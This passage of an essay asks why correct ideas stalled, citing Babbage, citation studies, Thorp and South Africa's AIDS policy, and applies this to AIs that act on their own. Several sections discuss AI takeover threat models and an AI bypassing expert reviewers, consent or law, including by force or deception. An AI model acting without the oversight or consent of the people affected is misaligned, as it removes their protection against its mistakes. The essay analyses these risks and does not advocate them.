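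This required magnetometers that a ship could tow, which were developed from wartime submarine detectors, and a way of dating young lava. In 1930 neither was good enough. Missing tools therefore seem to explain most of the stall.

Production capacity is the weakest of the four diagnoses, because continental drift is not a product. The closest equivalent is the capacity to survey whole oceans, which required many ships and a lot of naval funding. But the *Eltanin* profile came from a single crossing, so a small expedition with the right instruments might have been enough.

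The cause of the last ten years or so of the delay is harder to identify. By the mid-1950s, the magnetism of old rocks on land suggested that Europe and North America had moved relative to each other. This persuaded a number of British geophysicists, but most of their American colleagues doubted that the measurements were reliable. In 1963 the Canadian geologist Lawrence Morley had the same idea as Vine and Matthews, but two journals rejected his paper. A more receptive audience at this stage might have shortened the delay by several years, though in 1930 it would have made very little difference.

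### Babbage's Difference Engine

Somebody has since supplied one of the things Charles Babbage's calculating engines lacked. Babbage wanted a machine to replace the people who calculated mathematical tables by hand and made many mistakes. His difference engines needed only addition. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences rise by 2 each time. Adding 2 to 7 gives 9, and adding 9 to 16 gives the next square, 25. With more columns of differences, the same method works for more complicated formulas.

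Babbage's first design, Difference Engine No. 1, had about 25,000 parts. His engineer, Joseph Clement, made some 12,000 of them before the two men quarrelled in 1833 over the cost of moving the workshop. Between 1847 and 1849 Babbage designed a simpler machine, Difference Engine No. 2, and in 1852 he offered the plans to the government, which showed no interest. Histories of computing usually attribute the failure to Victorian engineering, which supposedly could not shape the parts precisely enough.

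In *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer*, Doron Swade points out that nobody at the time seems to have given this explanation. Swade was the curator of computing at the Science Museum in London, which set out in 1985 to build the second engine. Two of his colleagues measured surviving parts of the first engine and found that Clement could repeat a part to within 1.5 to 2 thousandths of an inch (about 0.04 to 0.05 millimetres). The museum chose a modern engineering standard that it was confident nineteenth-century craftsmen could have met. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel*, the builders took great care never to exceed the precision available to Babbage.

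The builders did use modern machinery to cut the parts, and welded some that Babbage would have forged. They also had to correct Babbage's drawings. The mechanism for carrying a digit from one column to the next could not work as drawn, so they reversed some of its parts. They added locks that he had left out, and gears that made the handle four times easier to turn. For these changes they used only methods and devices that Babbage could have used.

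Parts made by computer-controlled machines still did not fit well enough, so the engineers adjusted some by hand to within a few thousandths of an inch. The engine jammed repeatedly for months. On 29 November 1991 it completed its first full calculation, 100 values in a table of powers of seven, and Swade reported in 1993 that it had worked without error since. The museum finished the printer in 2002.

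This is strong evidence that a lack of precision did not prevent Babbage from building the engine, but weaker evidence that a Victorian workshop could have built it at a reasonable cost, because modern machines saved most of the labour of making thousands of parts. Clement's accounts allow a rough estimate of that cost. The first engine had cost £17,470 by 1834, or about £1.50 for each finished part. At that rate, the 8,000 parts of the second engine and its printer would have cost about £12,000, as much as 15 steam locomotives at the contemporary price of £784 each. At Clement's pace of around 1,200 parts a year, they would have taken nearly seven years to make.

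That was expensive but not impossible, since the government had already spent more on the first engine. In *Babbage Difference Engine #2*, a 1999 talk at Stanford University, Swade adds that Babbage had inherited £100,000 and could have paid for his engines himself. Most of the obstacles Swade describes were human. The government set no budget or delivery date, and Babbage publicly insulted the scientists whose support he needed. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, advised the government that the first engine was "worthless", and the government withdrew in 1842. Babbage put this down to a personal grudge.

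Airy's judgement may have been partly right, though. Some experts asked why anyone needed results to 30 or 50 digits when scientists could measure to only three or four. The engines built by Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son who had read about Babbage's work, are also a better test than the museum's of what a finished engine would have achieved. In 1843 they completed a smaller difference engine with a wooden frame, using simple hand tools and a primitive lathe. It worked, and they built two more. An observatory in Albany, New York, bought one of these and the British government's General Register Office used the other, but people still calculated most tables by hand.

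Babbage's idea therefore seems to have stalled mainly because too few people thought the result was worth the price, and the doubters may have been right. The museum's engine refutes a common account of why Babbage failed to build the machine. It does not show that the machine would have changed much if he had succeeded, and it settles nothing about his Analytical Engine, a much more ambitious design for a programmable computer that he kept revising until he died.

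### Potter's survey of inventions

The museum took six years to test one claim about one machine. Brian Potter's survey, which Marginal Revolution discussed in May 2026, covers far more cases in much less depth. Potter asked the AI model Claude for the earliest date at which each of 190 inventions was feasible, and got estimates for 166. An invention counted as feasible if, roughly, a workshop of the time could have built a working version.

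Under the latest-arrival rule, the mostly short waits after that date suggest that some scientific or technical requirement was often the last to arrive, or close to it. A more receptive public in earlier centuries would not have produced many of these inventions much sooner.

The criterion leaves out scale and demand, however, so a feasible date is only the earliest date at which someone could have made a single example. John Loud's ballpoint pen of 1888 would meet the criterion, although nobody could make a cheap and dependable one for another 60 years. Penicillin would meet it once a laboratory could purify enough for one patient. The survey therefore can't show how often production capacity held an invention back after somebody had made the first one, and a short gap in Potter's data could be followed by a very long stall.

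Long gaps are also hard to interpret. By Potter's criterion, the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late, and the Jacquard loom and canning came quite late. Anaesthesia is the closest of these to a stall, because the chemist Humphry Davy suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, but surgeons did not begin to use anaesthetics widely until the late 1840s. Chemists could already make the gas, so neither tools nor production capacity explains the delay well. But Davy's suggestion had neither a surgical trial nor an interested profession behind it, and the length of the gap doesn't show which absence mattered more.

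The dates are uncertain. Potter has published the full prompt and output for each invention, so other people can check the reasoning. But a language model learns much of its history from written accounts and may repeat their mistakes. A model trained mostly on older histories of computing might well classify Babbage's engine as impossible in the 1840s. A model could also date an invention too early. Marginal Revolution notes that inventions that look overdue sometimes turn out to have needed something nobody had thought of.

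Jason Crawford's discussion of early electronic computers on The Roots of Progress shows how wide the uncertainty can be. ENIAC, completed in 1945, used more than 17,000 vacuum tubes. Crawford thinks it plausible that such a machine had to wait for more reliable tubes. But he knows of no earlier attempt that failed because the tubes were bad, and some of the engineers found reliability less of a problem than they had feared. After 1907, then, the engineering may have lacked only a key insight. The two explanations could differ by decades on when such a machine became possible, even though people have studied ENIAC more closely than most inventions.

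### What citation records can show

Citation databases cover millions of papers, so they avoid the bias of studying only famous cases. They are most useful for estimating how common delayed recognition is.

Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, measured how long a paper "slept" with few citations, how many it received during that time, and how many it received in the next four years. Of about a million papers from 1988, 41 received at most one citation a year for ten years and then 21 to 30 in the following four. Only seven others were cited as rarely and then received more than 30. Van Raan fitted a formula to these counts in which doubling the number of later citations makes such papers about 97 times rarer, while doubling the length of sleep makes them only 6.5 times rarer. With looser limits, he could find 100 to 1,000 milder cases a year.

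Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, tried to do without such limits. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the actual count fell below the line in each year between. If *c* is the actual count and *ℓ* the height of the line, their "beauty coefficient" is

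B = sum over the years up to the peak of (*ℓ* − *c*) / max(1, *c*).

A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero. One with no citations for ten years and then 20 in the next year scores 90, and one that waits 50 years for the same 20 scores 490. The scores of 22 million papers ran from low to very high with no natural gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. Works in Progress took from this study an estimate a hundred times van Raan's, which must therefore depend on a choice of cut-off. Glänzel and Garfield found far fewer cases partly because they chose a strict cut-off of at least 50 later citations or ten times the journal's average.

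Some late bursts of citations could be luck. Burrell (2005) pointed out in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?* that if citation is a random process, a paper may "awaken" by chance. Ke and colleagues tested a version of this idea by shuffling the citations among physics papers while keeping each paper's total. The highest score in the shuffled data was 30, but some real papers scored over 1,700. This simple kind of luck therefore probably doesn't explain the extreme cases, though a more realistic random model might.

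A paper can still score high when its idea was never neglected. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper, which only looked neglected, scored 3,978, well above the 2,258 of the paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. Works in Progress gives two similar cases. Ronald Fisher's exact test, a way of checking whether two categories are related, dates from 1922 but seemed neglected until 2006. A 1949 paper on the Monte Carlo method, which uses random numbers for problems too complicated to solve directly, seemed neglected until 2004. Researchers had routinely used both methods throughout but had not cited the original papers, as often happens once a method is in the textbooks.

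Whether an article counts as a case of delayed recognition also depends on the database and rules used. When Mir and Ausloos looked up Garfield's 1980 article on delayed recognition, they found 45 citations in Scopus, 93 in the Web of Science and 205 in Google Scholar. The article was a sleeping beauty that awoke in 2007 under van Raan's rules, which exclude an author's citations of his own work, but it was not a case of delayed recognition under Garfield's own rules, which include them.

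Citation records are much less useful for finding causes, because the year in which a paper awakens is only loosely tied to when what it lacked became available. Convincing tests of Einstein's question came in the early 1980s, but Works in Progress places the rise in citations in the late 1980s, and the method that Ke and colleagues used puts the awakening in 1994. Anyone who worked backwards from 1994 would look for the missing tool in the wrong decade.

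Ke and colleagues also found that about 80 percent of the papers with the highest scores got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Researchers in those disciplines may never have seen the papers, which would be an audience problem, or they may have had no use for them until something else changed. The second explanation fits the recipe for graphite oxide that William Hummers and Richard Offeman published in 1958. Its citations surged in the 2000s because the material was useful for making graphene, so more publicity in 1970 would hardly have helped.

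One of the 60 delayed papers that Glänzel and Garfield found is similar. It explained in 1980 why the semiconductor gallium nitride glows yellow. It received two citations before 1992 and 20 to 30 a year from 1996. Bright blue lights made from gallium nitride appeared between those dates, so better manufacturing probably created the interest. The citation counts alone would fit equally well if researchers had simply overlooked the paper.

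To learn the cause, someone usually has to ask the people involved. Van Raan did this for the most extreme case in his data, a 1986 paper by the physicist Larry Romans on a theory of gravity. Nobody cited it until Joseph Polchinski in 1995. From the two physicists' comments, van Raan concluded that string theorists had not been ready for the idea in 1986. By 1995 Polchinski had rediscovered the phenomenon, and a colleague then remembered the earlier paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute. The paper had lacked both a theory that could use it and readers who knew about it.

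## Why the cause would matter for an AI that acts

Historians may never settle what held back many of these ideas. This uncertainty does little harm for most purposes, but it matters more for forecasts about an *acting system*, an AI that carries out plans itself instead of only advising people.

### The argument step by step

The argument that past stalls have a bearing on an acting system runs as follows:

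1. Some correct ideas stalled because of what other people knew, believed or were willing to do.
2. A person who is convinced of an idea can use it without their agreement, provided that everything the use requires is within that person's control.
3. An acting system could likewise use an idea that it alone believes, in the sense that it alone makes plans on the assumption that the idea is true.
4. Factories, materials and instruments are not beliefs, so being right about an idea does not supply them.
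5. An acting system might therefore get past an unreceptive audience, but not past a lack of physical capacity.

The second step works only for ideas that one person can put to use. A plant breeder who trusted Mendel's ratios in 1866 could have used them to plan crosses without convincing any botanists. Someone certain of continental drift in 1930 could have done little with it except tell other people, because the idea's main effect was to change what scientists thought.

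The fourth step is too simple, because production capacity is partly knowledge. The Peoria laboratory raised the yield of penicillin with a different broth and a different mould, and a better-informed team might have found both sooner. The economist Noah Smith describes a modern case on his blog, Noahpinion. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Zeiss could not write down how it does this, because the process depends on many small tricks known by different employees. Smith expects AI to learn such tricks quickly from sensors in a working factory, so someone would still need the factory.

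Missing evidence is a problem for an AI that acts too, because it has to know which unpopular ideas are correct. In the invented example about Avery's results, a careful biologist in 1944 gave DNA a 17 percent chance of being the genetic material. A perfect reasoner with the same papers and starting assumptions would have reached the same figure. Many unpopular ideas are wrong, and a system that acts without convincing anybody loses the protection doubters provide against mistakes like the vitamin C treatment for cancer.

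### An adviser and an actor

Suppose two AI systems read Marshall and Warren's 1988 trial of ulcer treatment, and both conclude that doctors should treat infected ulcer patients with bismuth and an antibiotic.

An AI that can only give advice might change little before the official recommendation in 1994, because gastroenterologists who doubt Marshall have no obvious reason to trust an AI that agrees with him. An AI that runs a group of clinics and has the authority to choose treatments can start within weeks, because pharmacies already stock the drugs. If it clears the infection in 1,000 patients, the trial's relapse rates (84 percent with the bacteria, 21 percent without) suggest about 630 fewer relapses in the first year.

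Marshall's group was already treating patients this way at Fremantle Hospital, so acting on a minority view does not require an AI. But the group controlled the treatment of very few people, and patients elsewhere gained nothing until their own doctors changed their minds. The benefit of acting without first persuading an audience depends on how much the actor controls, which other people usually decide. In the example, somebody had to put the system in charge of the clinics, the staff had to follow its instructions and the patients had to consent, so the system still depended on an audience, though a smaller one.

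In Oxford in 1941, an AI that could act would have done little better than one that could only advise. Florey's team already believed in penicillin and ran its own laboratory, but its first patient died after the drug ran out.

Some audiences also control what an AI needs in order to act. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama recalls hearing an engineer at a leading AI company predict that AI would soon be able to provide clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good water system looks like. But residents do not want to pay more for water, workers at the water authority fear for their jobs, businesses do not want their streets dug up, and armed gangs make money by reselling water. An AI with money and machines could lay the pipes, but unless it used force or deception, it would still need permission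 to dig from people who can physically stop the work.

### What stalled discoveries suggest about catastrophic risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI far more intelligent than people would probably cause human extinction. Their case depends partly on the claim that better thinking soon brings power. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page in the book's online supplement, cites the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated other peoples with fairly small advantages in technology and planning.

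In the history of discovery, people with exceptional insight have seldom got far ahead of everyone else. *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010) reports the psychologist Dean Simonton's finding that the most prominent scientists took part in the most simultaneous discoveries. Lord Kelvin was involved in 30 of them. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) similarly argues that inventions appear soon after their prerequisites do. In 1886, for example, an American and a Frenchman independently found the same way to smelt aluminium.

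People who did get far ahead often gained little from it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), no rocket reached space for another 41 years. Jason Crawford, on The Roots of Progress, does not credit Babbage with inventing the computer, because he thinks nobody could have built Babbage's unfinished design with the technology of the day. Perhaps an AI's insights would not quickly bring it power either.

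How reassuring these cases are depends on why the ideas stalled. Tsiolkovsky could not have flown to space, however firmly he believed in his equations, because he had no suitable engine and no industry to build one. An AI with an equally good idea could face the same problem. Ahlquist's theory of adrenaline is much less reassuring, because it stalled mainly because other people didn't believe it. An AI that can act could use a similar theory to design drugs without first publishing it in a journal.

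An invented example shows how much the mix of causes could matter. Suppose 100 ideas each stalled for 30 years. In 70 cases, a receptive audience arrived last, 20 years after everything else was ready. In the other 30, production capacity arrived last. An actor that could act without an audience would have waited 16 years on average instead of 30. If the audience had arrived last in only 30 cases, the average would have fallen only to 24 years. The length of the wait for an audience matters as much as the share of cases. If that wait had been five years in the 70 cases, the average would have been 26.5 years. A finding that a missing audience caused most stalls would therefore weaken the reassurance without removing it.

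History may also be a poor guide to dangerous uses of a discovery, even where the obstacle was production capacity. Manufacturers had to make tonnes of penicillin because each dose could be used only once, whereas a contagious microbe copies itself. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. It is hard to know whether that would be enough, but the long wait for penicillin is only weak evidence that it wouldn't be.

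Another argument for catastrophic risk doesn't depend on AIs having exceptional insight. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (Cold Takes) that AIs no more capable than people could defeat humanity if their numbers and resources grew to rival ours. Neglected geniuses worked alone or in small groups, so their history provides little evidence about this possibility.

Physical capacity also matters to an AI that depends on people to keep it running. Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems with their own mines, factories and robots, which would need nothing from humans. Until such systems exist, an AI that destroyed human industry would also lose its supply of electricity and chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long this protection will last. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI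 is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen.

### Amodei's list of limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tried to list what would hold back a very capable AI in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mainly about AI's benefits. The "powerful AI" he describes would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could also act, working on a task for days or weeks, ordering materials and directing experiments through a computer. Millions of copies could run at 10 to 100 times human speed. In his later essay on risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that he is concerned with the same level of AI.

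Amodei borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, the extra output that comes from adding more of one thing. For example, more pilots are little help to an air force that has run out of planes. He asks what more intelligence would achieve when other things are scarce, and suggests five limits. The last column of the table compares these limits with the four causes of stalls, which he does not discuss.

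| Amodei's limit | One of his examples | Closest cause of a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a certain time | No single cause; it slows the supply of evidence, tools and products |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them | Missing evidence, and the missing tools to obtain it |
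| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies under gravity is chaotic | None |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Unreceptive audience, in part |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Intrinsic complexity limits what anyone can know, so it does not explain why a correct idea stalls. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so even a far better reasoner can predict only slightly further ahead. Physical laws do not explain stalling either, because an idea that conflicts with them is wrong. The speed of the outside world affects how long it takes to supply whatever is missing. Marshall and Warren's trial had to follow patients for a year to learn whether their ulcers came back in that time, and cleverer researchers could not have shortened the wait.

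Amodei's list has no separate entry for production capacity, although he mentions the time it takes to build hardware. He is mostly interested in biological discoveries, which he thinks depend more on ingenuity than on massive resources. The missing entry for production capacity is the most important gap in his list for the argument about AI systems that act.

Amodei leaves missing theories off the list because he expects intelligence to supply them. His main example is CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria that biologists now use to edit genes. He notes that they had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could repurpose it. A lack of insight probably caused only part of the delay. For much of that time, biologists had seen CRISPR's repeated DNA sequences but didn't know what they did, and they needed more virus genomes to recognise that the DNA between the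 repeats came from viruses.

Human constraints include laws as well as unreceptive audiences. A doctor who fully believes in a new drug still has to obey the law on clinical trials. Amodei thinks many of these constraints are inefficient or harmful, but writes that an aligned AI, one whose goals fit what people want, would not want to break laws, harm people or damage society to get around them. With an unaligned AI, he adds, "we're back to talking about risks".

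An aligned AI could use some ideas that most experts doubt, as the imaginary clinics did with their patients' consent, but it would stop where people refused or the law forbade it. Only a misaligned AI, or one whose owner did not care about the law, could disregard everybody. So if most past ideas stalled for lack of an audience, that would be a stronger reason to fear a misaligned AI than to expect rapid benefits from an aligned one.

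Amodei drew a similar contrast in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, which a reader quotes in the discussion of *Dario probably doesn’t believe in superintelligence*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. He said that an AI that "didn't have to care about us humans" could perhaps go to Mars and build automated factories there, but that improving human society humanely has a maximum speed. He seems to think that much of the delay would come from consideration for people, not just from physics.

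### Do the limits last?

Amodei expects some of the limits he describes to weaken over time as AI finds ways around them. An AI that at first has to wait for animal experiments might develop a way to learn the same things from cells in a dish. It might help build a larger particle accelerator, or improve the system of clinical trials. But he thinks AI will never overcome physical laws, and that other limits may never disappear completely.

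His educated guess is that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold acceleration. He rejects both the view that it would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years of progress into one, because researchers have to repeat experiments and redesign equipment a certain number of times, and each round takes time.

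Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what the AI can do. They criticise "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle outside the laboratory, and link to Amodei's essay as an example. This is somewhat unfair to Amodei, whose list includes human constraints, but he does expect AI to get around many of them, while Kapoor and colleagues think that people will have to reform their institutions.

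In medicine, for example, some people predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and others answer that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are a bottleneck, but think the next question is how to make drug testing faster, for instance by using computer simulations or rethinking how regulators work. They do not regard the audience as fixed, or think that an AI can just bypass it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet.

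Recent experience gives this view some support. Noahpinion observed in 2026 that daily life had changed little, even though AI had just disproved an 87-year-old mathematical conjecture. But most AI systems still work for organisations that people run, so this is better evidence about advisers and assistants than about systems that could act against people's wishes. Barnett and colleagues expect fully autonomous systems to outcompete tools that assist people, because those tools can work no faster than their users.

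Yudkowsky and Soares think that enough intelligence would overcome nearly every limit, but *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* begins with an example of a limit that would remain. A shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster. An AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people might likewise spend most of its time waiting for experiments.

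Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this comparison is too pessimistic because a good thinker can also reduce the waiting. It might find the answer in old data, invent a quicker test, run many rough tests at once, or build a device that works whichever theory is true. For example, they think scientists should have accepted general relativity without waiting for the eclipse observations of 1919, because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not. They conclude that the need for data is probably "a lot weaker" a constraint than it seems.

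The example is fairly good evidence that people sometimes ask for more data than they need. It is less helpful on physical capacity, because satellite navigation, which relies on Einstein's theory, still had to wait for satellites. Another cited example is the Human Genome Project, in which researchers kept finding ways around bottlenecks. The project cost $300 million less than the planned $3 billion and finished two years early out of a planned 15. That is impressive for a large project, but it is only about 13 percent less time. Far more capable researchers might have saved more, but we can't tell how much from this example.

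The LessWrong post about Amodei similarly claims that vast differences in intelligence could produce results that look like magic and get around what seem to humans to be fundamental bottlenecks. One commenter argues that the point where more intelligence stops helping is probably far above the human level, because people differ greatly in ability even though all human brains run on about 20 watts. The commenter also notes that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard and asks why, in principle, anyone who knows them would need experiments.

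Other commenters answer that the laws of physics do not describe the starting point. Someone who knew all of physics would still have to find out what a dog is, or how a particular cell works. Kevin Kelly made a broader version of this objection on his blog, The Technium, where he called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He thought that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading the existing scientific literature. The commenter accepted that a superintelligence would need more data, but doubted that it would need the same kind or amount as people do. The two sides disagree about how much observation a very good reasoner needs, and neither offers an estimate.

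Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories, which would also make a lack of production capacity temporary. How long the shortage lasted would depend on how fast each generation of factories could build the next. Epoch AI argues that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies would be for them. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying the number of AIs, their speed and the equipment they control, and estimating how long they would take. It knows of only one public example, Damon Binder's analysis of a simple solar power system built with abundant robot labour. Binder found that the system's capacity could double in a matter of weeks.

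## Whether an AI can do without a receptive audience

How much an AI that can take actions could do with an idea nobody else believes depends on whose cooperation the idea requires. A trader can use a pricing formula without convincing anyone it is right, but a new hospital rule has no effect until the staff follow it.

### Three kinds of use

| Use | Whose cooperation it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
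| Private use | People who provide ordinary services and need not know about the idea | Trading on a pricing formula |
| Open use | A few willing people at first, then anyone who sees the results and copies them | A clinic that treats ulcers with antibiotics |
| Adoption | Everyone whose changed behaviour is the effect | A hospital rule, an approved drug, a technical standard |

Using an idea privately still involves other people, such as a broker, but they don't have to agree with it. An AI that found a faster way to do a calculation could use it in its own work without persuading any mathematicians.

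Using a discovery openly can end a stall by producing evidence. At the relapse rates in Marshall and Warren's trial, a clinic that cleared the infection in ten ulcer patients could expect about two to relapse within a year instead of eight, and a neighbouring doctor might well notice the difference. This works less well when results take decades or vary widely between patients. Doctors can also copy a treatment that doesn't work.

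When a discovery has an effect only if people adopt it, an AI gains nothing by bypassing them. A better electrical plug is useless in a country where every socket has the old shape. Likewise, getting a drug approved requires convincing regulators, because approval is their decision.

Many ideas have more than one use. A breeder could have used Mendel's ratios privately, and the neighbours could have copied the crosses, but genetics could not have become a science until biologists took up the idea.

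### Edward Thorp's warrants

The American mathematician Edward Thorp used a method of pricing options to trade before Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published the standard theory in 1973. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie reconstructed the history from publications and interviews in *An Equation and its Worlds* (2003). In his account, Thorp started with casinos. In 1961 he took $10,000 of other people's money to Nevada and turned it into $21,000 in thirty hours of blackjack by keeping track of the cards already dealt. But casinos can object to players who win too much, and in 1964 somebody put knock-out drops in Thorp's coffee while he was playing baccarat.

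He turned to financial markets, particularly warrants. A warrant gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, until a certain date. If the strike price is $100 and the share is at $120 on that date, the warrant is worth $20. If the share is below $100, the warrant is worthless. It is harder to work out what the warrant is worth before that date.

In *Beat the Market* (1967), Thorp and the economist Sheen Kassouf explained how to profit from overpriced warrants. The trader sells borrowed warrants, hoping to buy them back for less, and buys some of the shares to offset losses if the share price rises. If a warrant's price moves by $1 when the share moves by $3, the trader buys one share for every three warrants sold. A $3 rise in the share price then gains $3 on the share and loses about $3 on the warrants. Kassouf had rediscovered this kind of trade,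 which a book had described as early as 1931.

To decide which warrants cost too much, they first used a curve that Kassouf had fitted to past prices. Thorp wanted a formula with a better basis. He assumed that share prices move randomly, in proportion to their current level, and averaged the warrant's final value over all the possible outcomes. Case Sprenkle, a graduate student at Yale, had already done this, but his answer depended on how fast investors expected the share to rise, which he could not measure. Thorp simply assumed that the share would rise at the interest rate on a riskless loan. In modern notation, this gives

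V = *x* e^(*rT*) N(*d*₁) − *c* N(*d*₂),

where

*d*₁ = [ln(*x*/*c*) + (*r* + σ²/2)*T*] / (σ√*T*) and *d*₂ = *d*₁ − σ√*T*.

Here *x* is the share price, *c* the strike price, *r* the interest rate, *T* the number of years left and σ the volatility, a measure of how much the share price varies in a year. N(*d*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *d*.

The Black–Scholes formula is Thorp's formula multiplied by e^(−*rT*), which converts a future payment into its value today. For a warrant on a $100 share with a strike price of $100, one year left, 30 percent volatility and 5 percent interest, Thorp's formula gives $14.96 and the Black–Scholes formula gives $14.23. By either formula, a price of $20 is far too high. Thorp left out the extra factor because brokers kept the money from short sales until the trade was over, so he could not earn interest on it.

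Some of this story rests on Thorp's word alone. The method of offsetting risk is in the 1967 book, and Thorp published the general formula in 1969. MacKenzie cites both Kassouf and Thorp for how they adjusted their trades as prices moved. But only Thorp, in an interview with MacKenzie, says that he took the crucial step of using the riskless interest rate and began trading on the result in 1967. The report that Kassouf more than doubled $100,000 in four years comes from the two men's own book. There is therefore good evidence that they had a workable method before economists had explained it, but weaker evidence that Thorp was using almost the Black–Scholes formula six years before it was published.

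The well-documented part is enough to show that private use is possible. Thorp did not need other traders to accept his method. His profits depended on their not using it, because correctly priced warrants would have left him nothing to exploit. This also limited his profits to what other people lost by trading at the wrong price.

The theory had much larger effects once other people adopted it. According to MacKenzie, the market in options and other derivatives was tiny in 1970, and by December 2002 the contracts outstanding worldwide came to $165.6 trillion. He argues that the theory helped create this market and became more accurate as a result. No single trader could have achieved that by keeping the formula secret.

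An AI with good private ideas might earn money in a similar way, then use it to pay for staff and equipment even if the people providing them did not share its beliefs. This is probably the best reason to think that private use could matter beyond a single trade. But suppliers or the authorities could still refuse to cooperate.

### When the doubters are right

A trader with a bad formula usually loses his own money and finds out fairly soon. Mistakes are more dangerous when they harm other people. Polanyi thought that an audience's neglect of implausible ideas protects against mistakes, and an actor that ignores its audience gives up that protection.

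Suppose, as an invented example, that experts doubt 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are correct. An AI accepts 40 of the correct ideas and a tenth of the 950 wrong ones. If it acts alone, it uses 40 correct ideas and 95 wrong ones. If it must also convince reviewers, whose mistakes are independent of the AI's and who reject half of the correct ideas and nine-tenths of the wrong ones, it uses 20 correct ideas and about 10 wrong ones. Bypassing the reviewers would therefore double the number of correct ideas in use and multiply the number of wrong ones by ten.

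If the AI accepted only one in a hundred wrong ideas, it could act alone on 40 correct ideas and about 10 wrong ones. That would be as many mistakes as in the reviewed case, but twice as many correct ideas used. Whether the AI should bypass review depends on how often it is wrong about the ideas that experts reject, and on how much harm a wrong idea does. A good record on ordinary questions would not be enough to determine either.

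South Africa's AIDS policy is a real example of acting on a wrong idea. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki said that zidovudine, an HIV drug, was toxic and that the government would not provide it. He then questioned, as Duesberg had, whether HIV causes AIDS. The government also restricted nevirapine, which helps prevent mothers from passing the virus to their babies, although the manufacturer had offered to supply it free for five years. The government could do this without convincing AIDS researchers because it controlled what public clinics could prescribe.

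Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, compared the treatment that patients received from 2000 to 2005 with what they judged feasible. For each year, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the gap between the two. In 2004, for example, about 320,000 people died of AIDS. Roughly 10 percent of the people who needed the drugs were receiving them, and Chigwedere and colleagues thought 40 percent could have been. The gap of 30 percentage points gives 96,000 lives lost. They added up the years and then varied the assumptions:

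| Assumption | Lives lost, 2000–2005 |
|---|---|
| Treatment could have reached 50% of those in need by 2005 | 334,300 |
| It could have reached only 40% | 226,800 |
| It could have reached 70%, about the level in Namibia | 503,300 |
| 50% again, but with about 50,000 fewer AIDS deaths a year | 240,000 |

They also estimated that about 35,000 babies were born with HIV because the government did not run a feasible nevirapine programme.

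The totals are estimates from a model, not a count of deaths. A "life lost" here means someone died without treatment that would have added an average of 6.7 years. The feasible level of treatment is a judgement, but the main assumption seems cautious, since Botswana reached 85 percent.

Nicoli Nattrass had already made a separate estimate, using the Western Cape, a province that defied the national policy, as a comparison. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* reports that Nattrass put the preventable deaths at 343,000 between 1999 and 2007. Her total is close to the other estimate but covers a longer period, so it implies perhaps a third fewer deaths a year.

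Belief may not have been the government's only motive, since Hook points out that the policy also avoided considerable spending. But cost cannot explain why the government restricted a free drug or obstructed a $72 million grant to the province of KwaZulu-Natal from the Global Fund, an international body that pays for AIDS treatment.

Mbeki's government and the imaginary AI that runs ulcer clinics both act against prevailing medical opinion, and both have enough authority to do so. The clinics would help their patients only because the theory about ulcers happens to be correct. The Western Cape could limit the damage Mbeki's government did because the national government did not control everything. If the government had been right about the drugs, the Western Cape's defiance would have harmed patients.

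### Mathematical proofs

AI has come closest to doing without expert judgement in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. The proof's author first has to write it in a formal language, such as Lean, with every step small enough to check mechanically. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the purpose as removing "expertise and persuasion" from the process.

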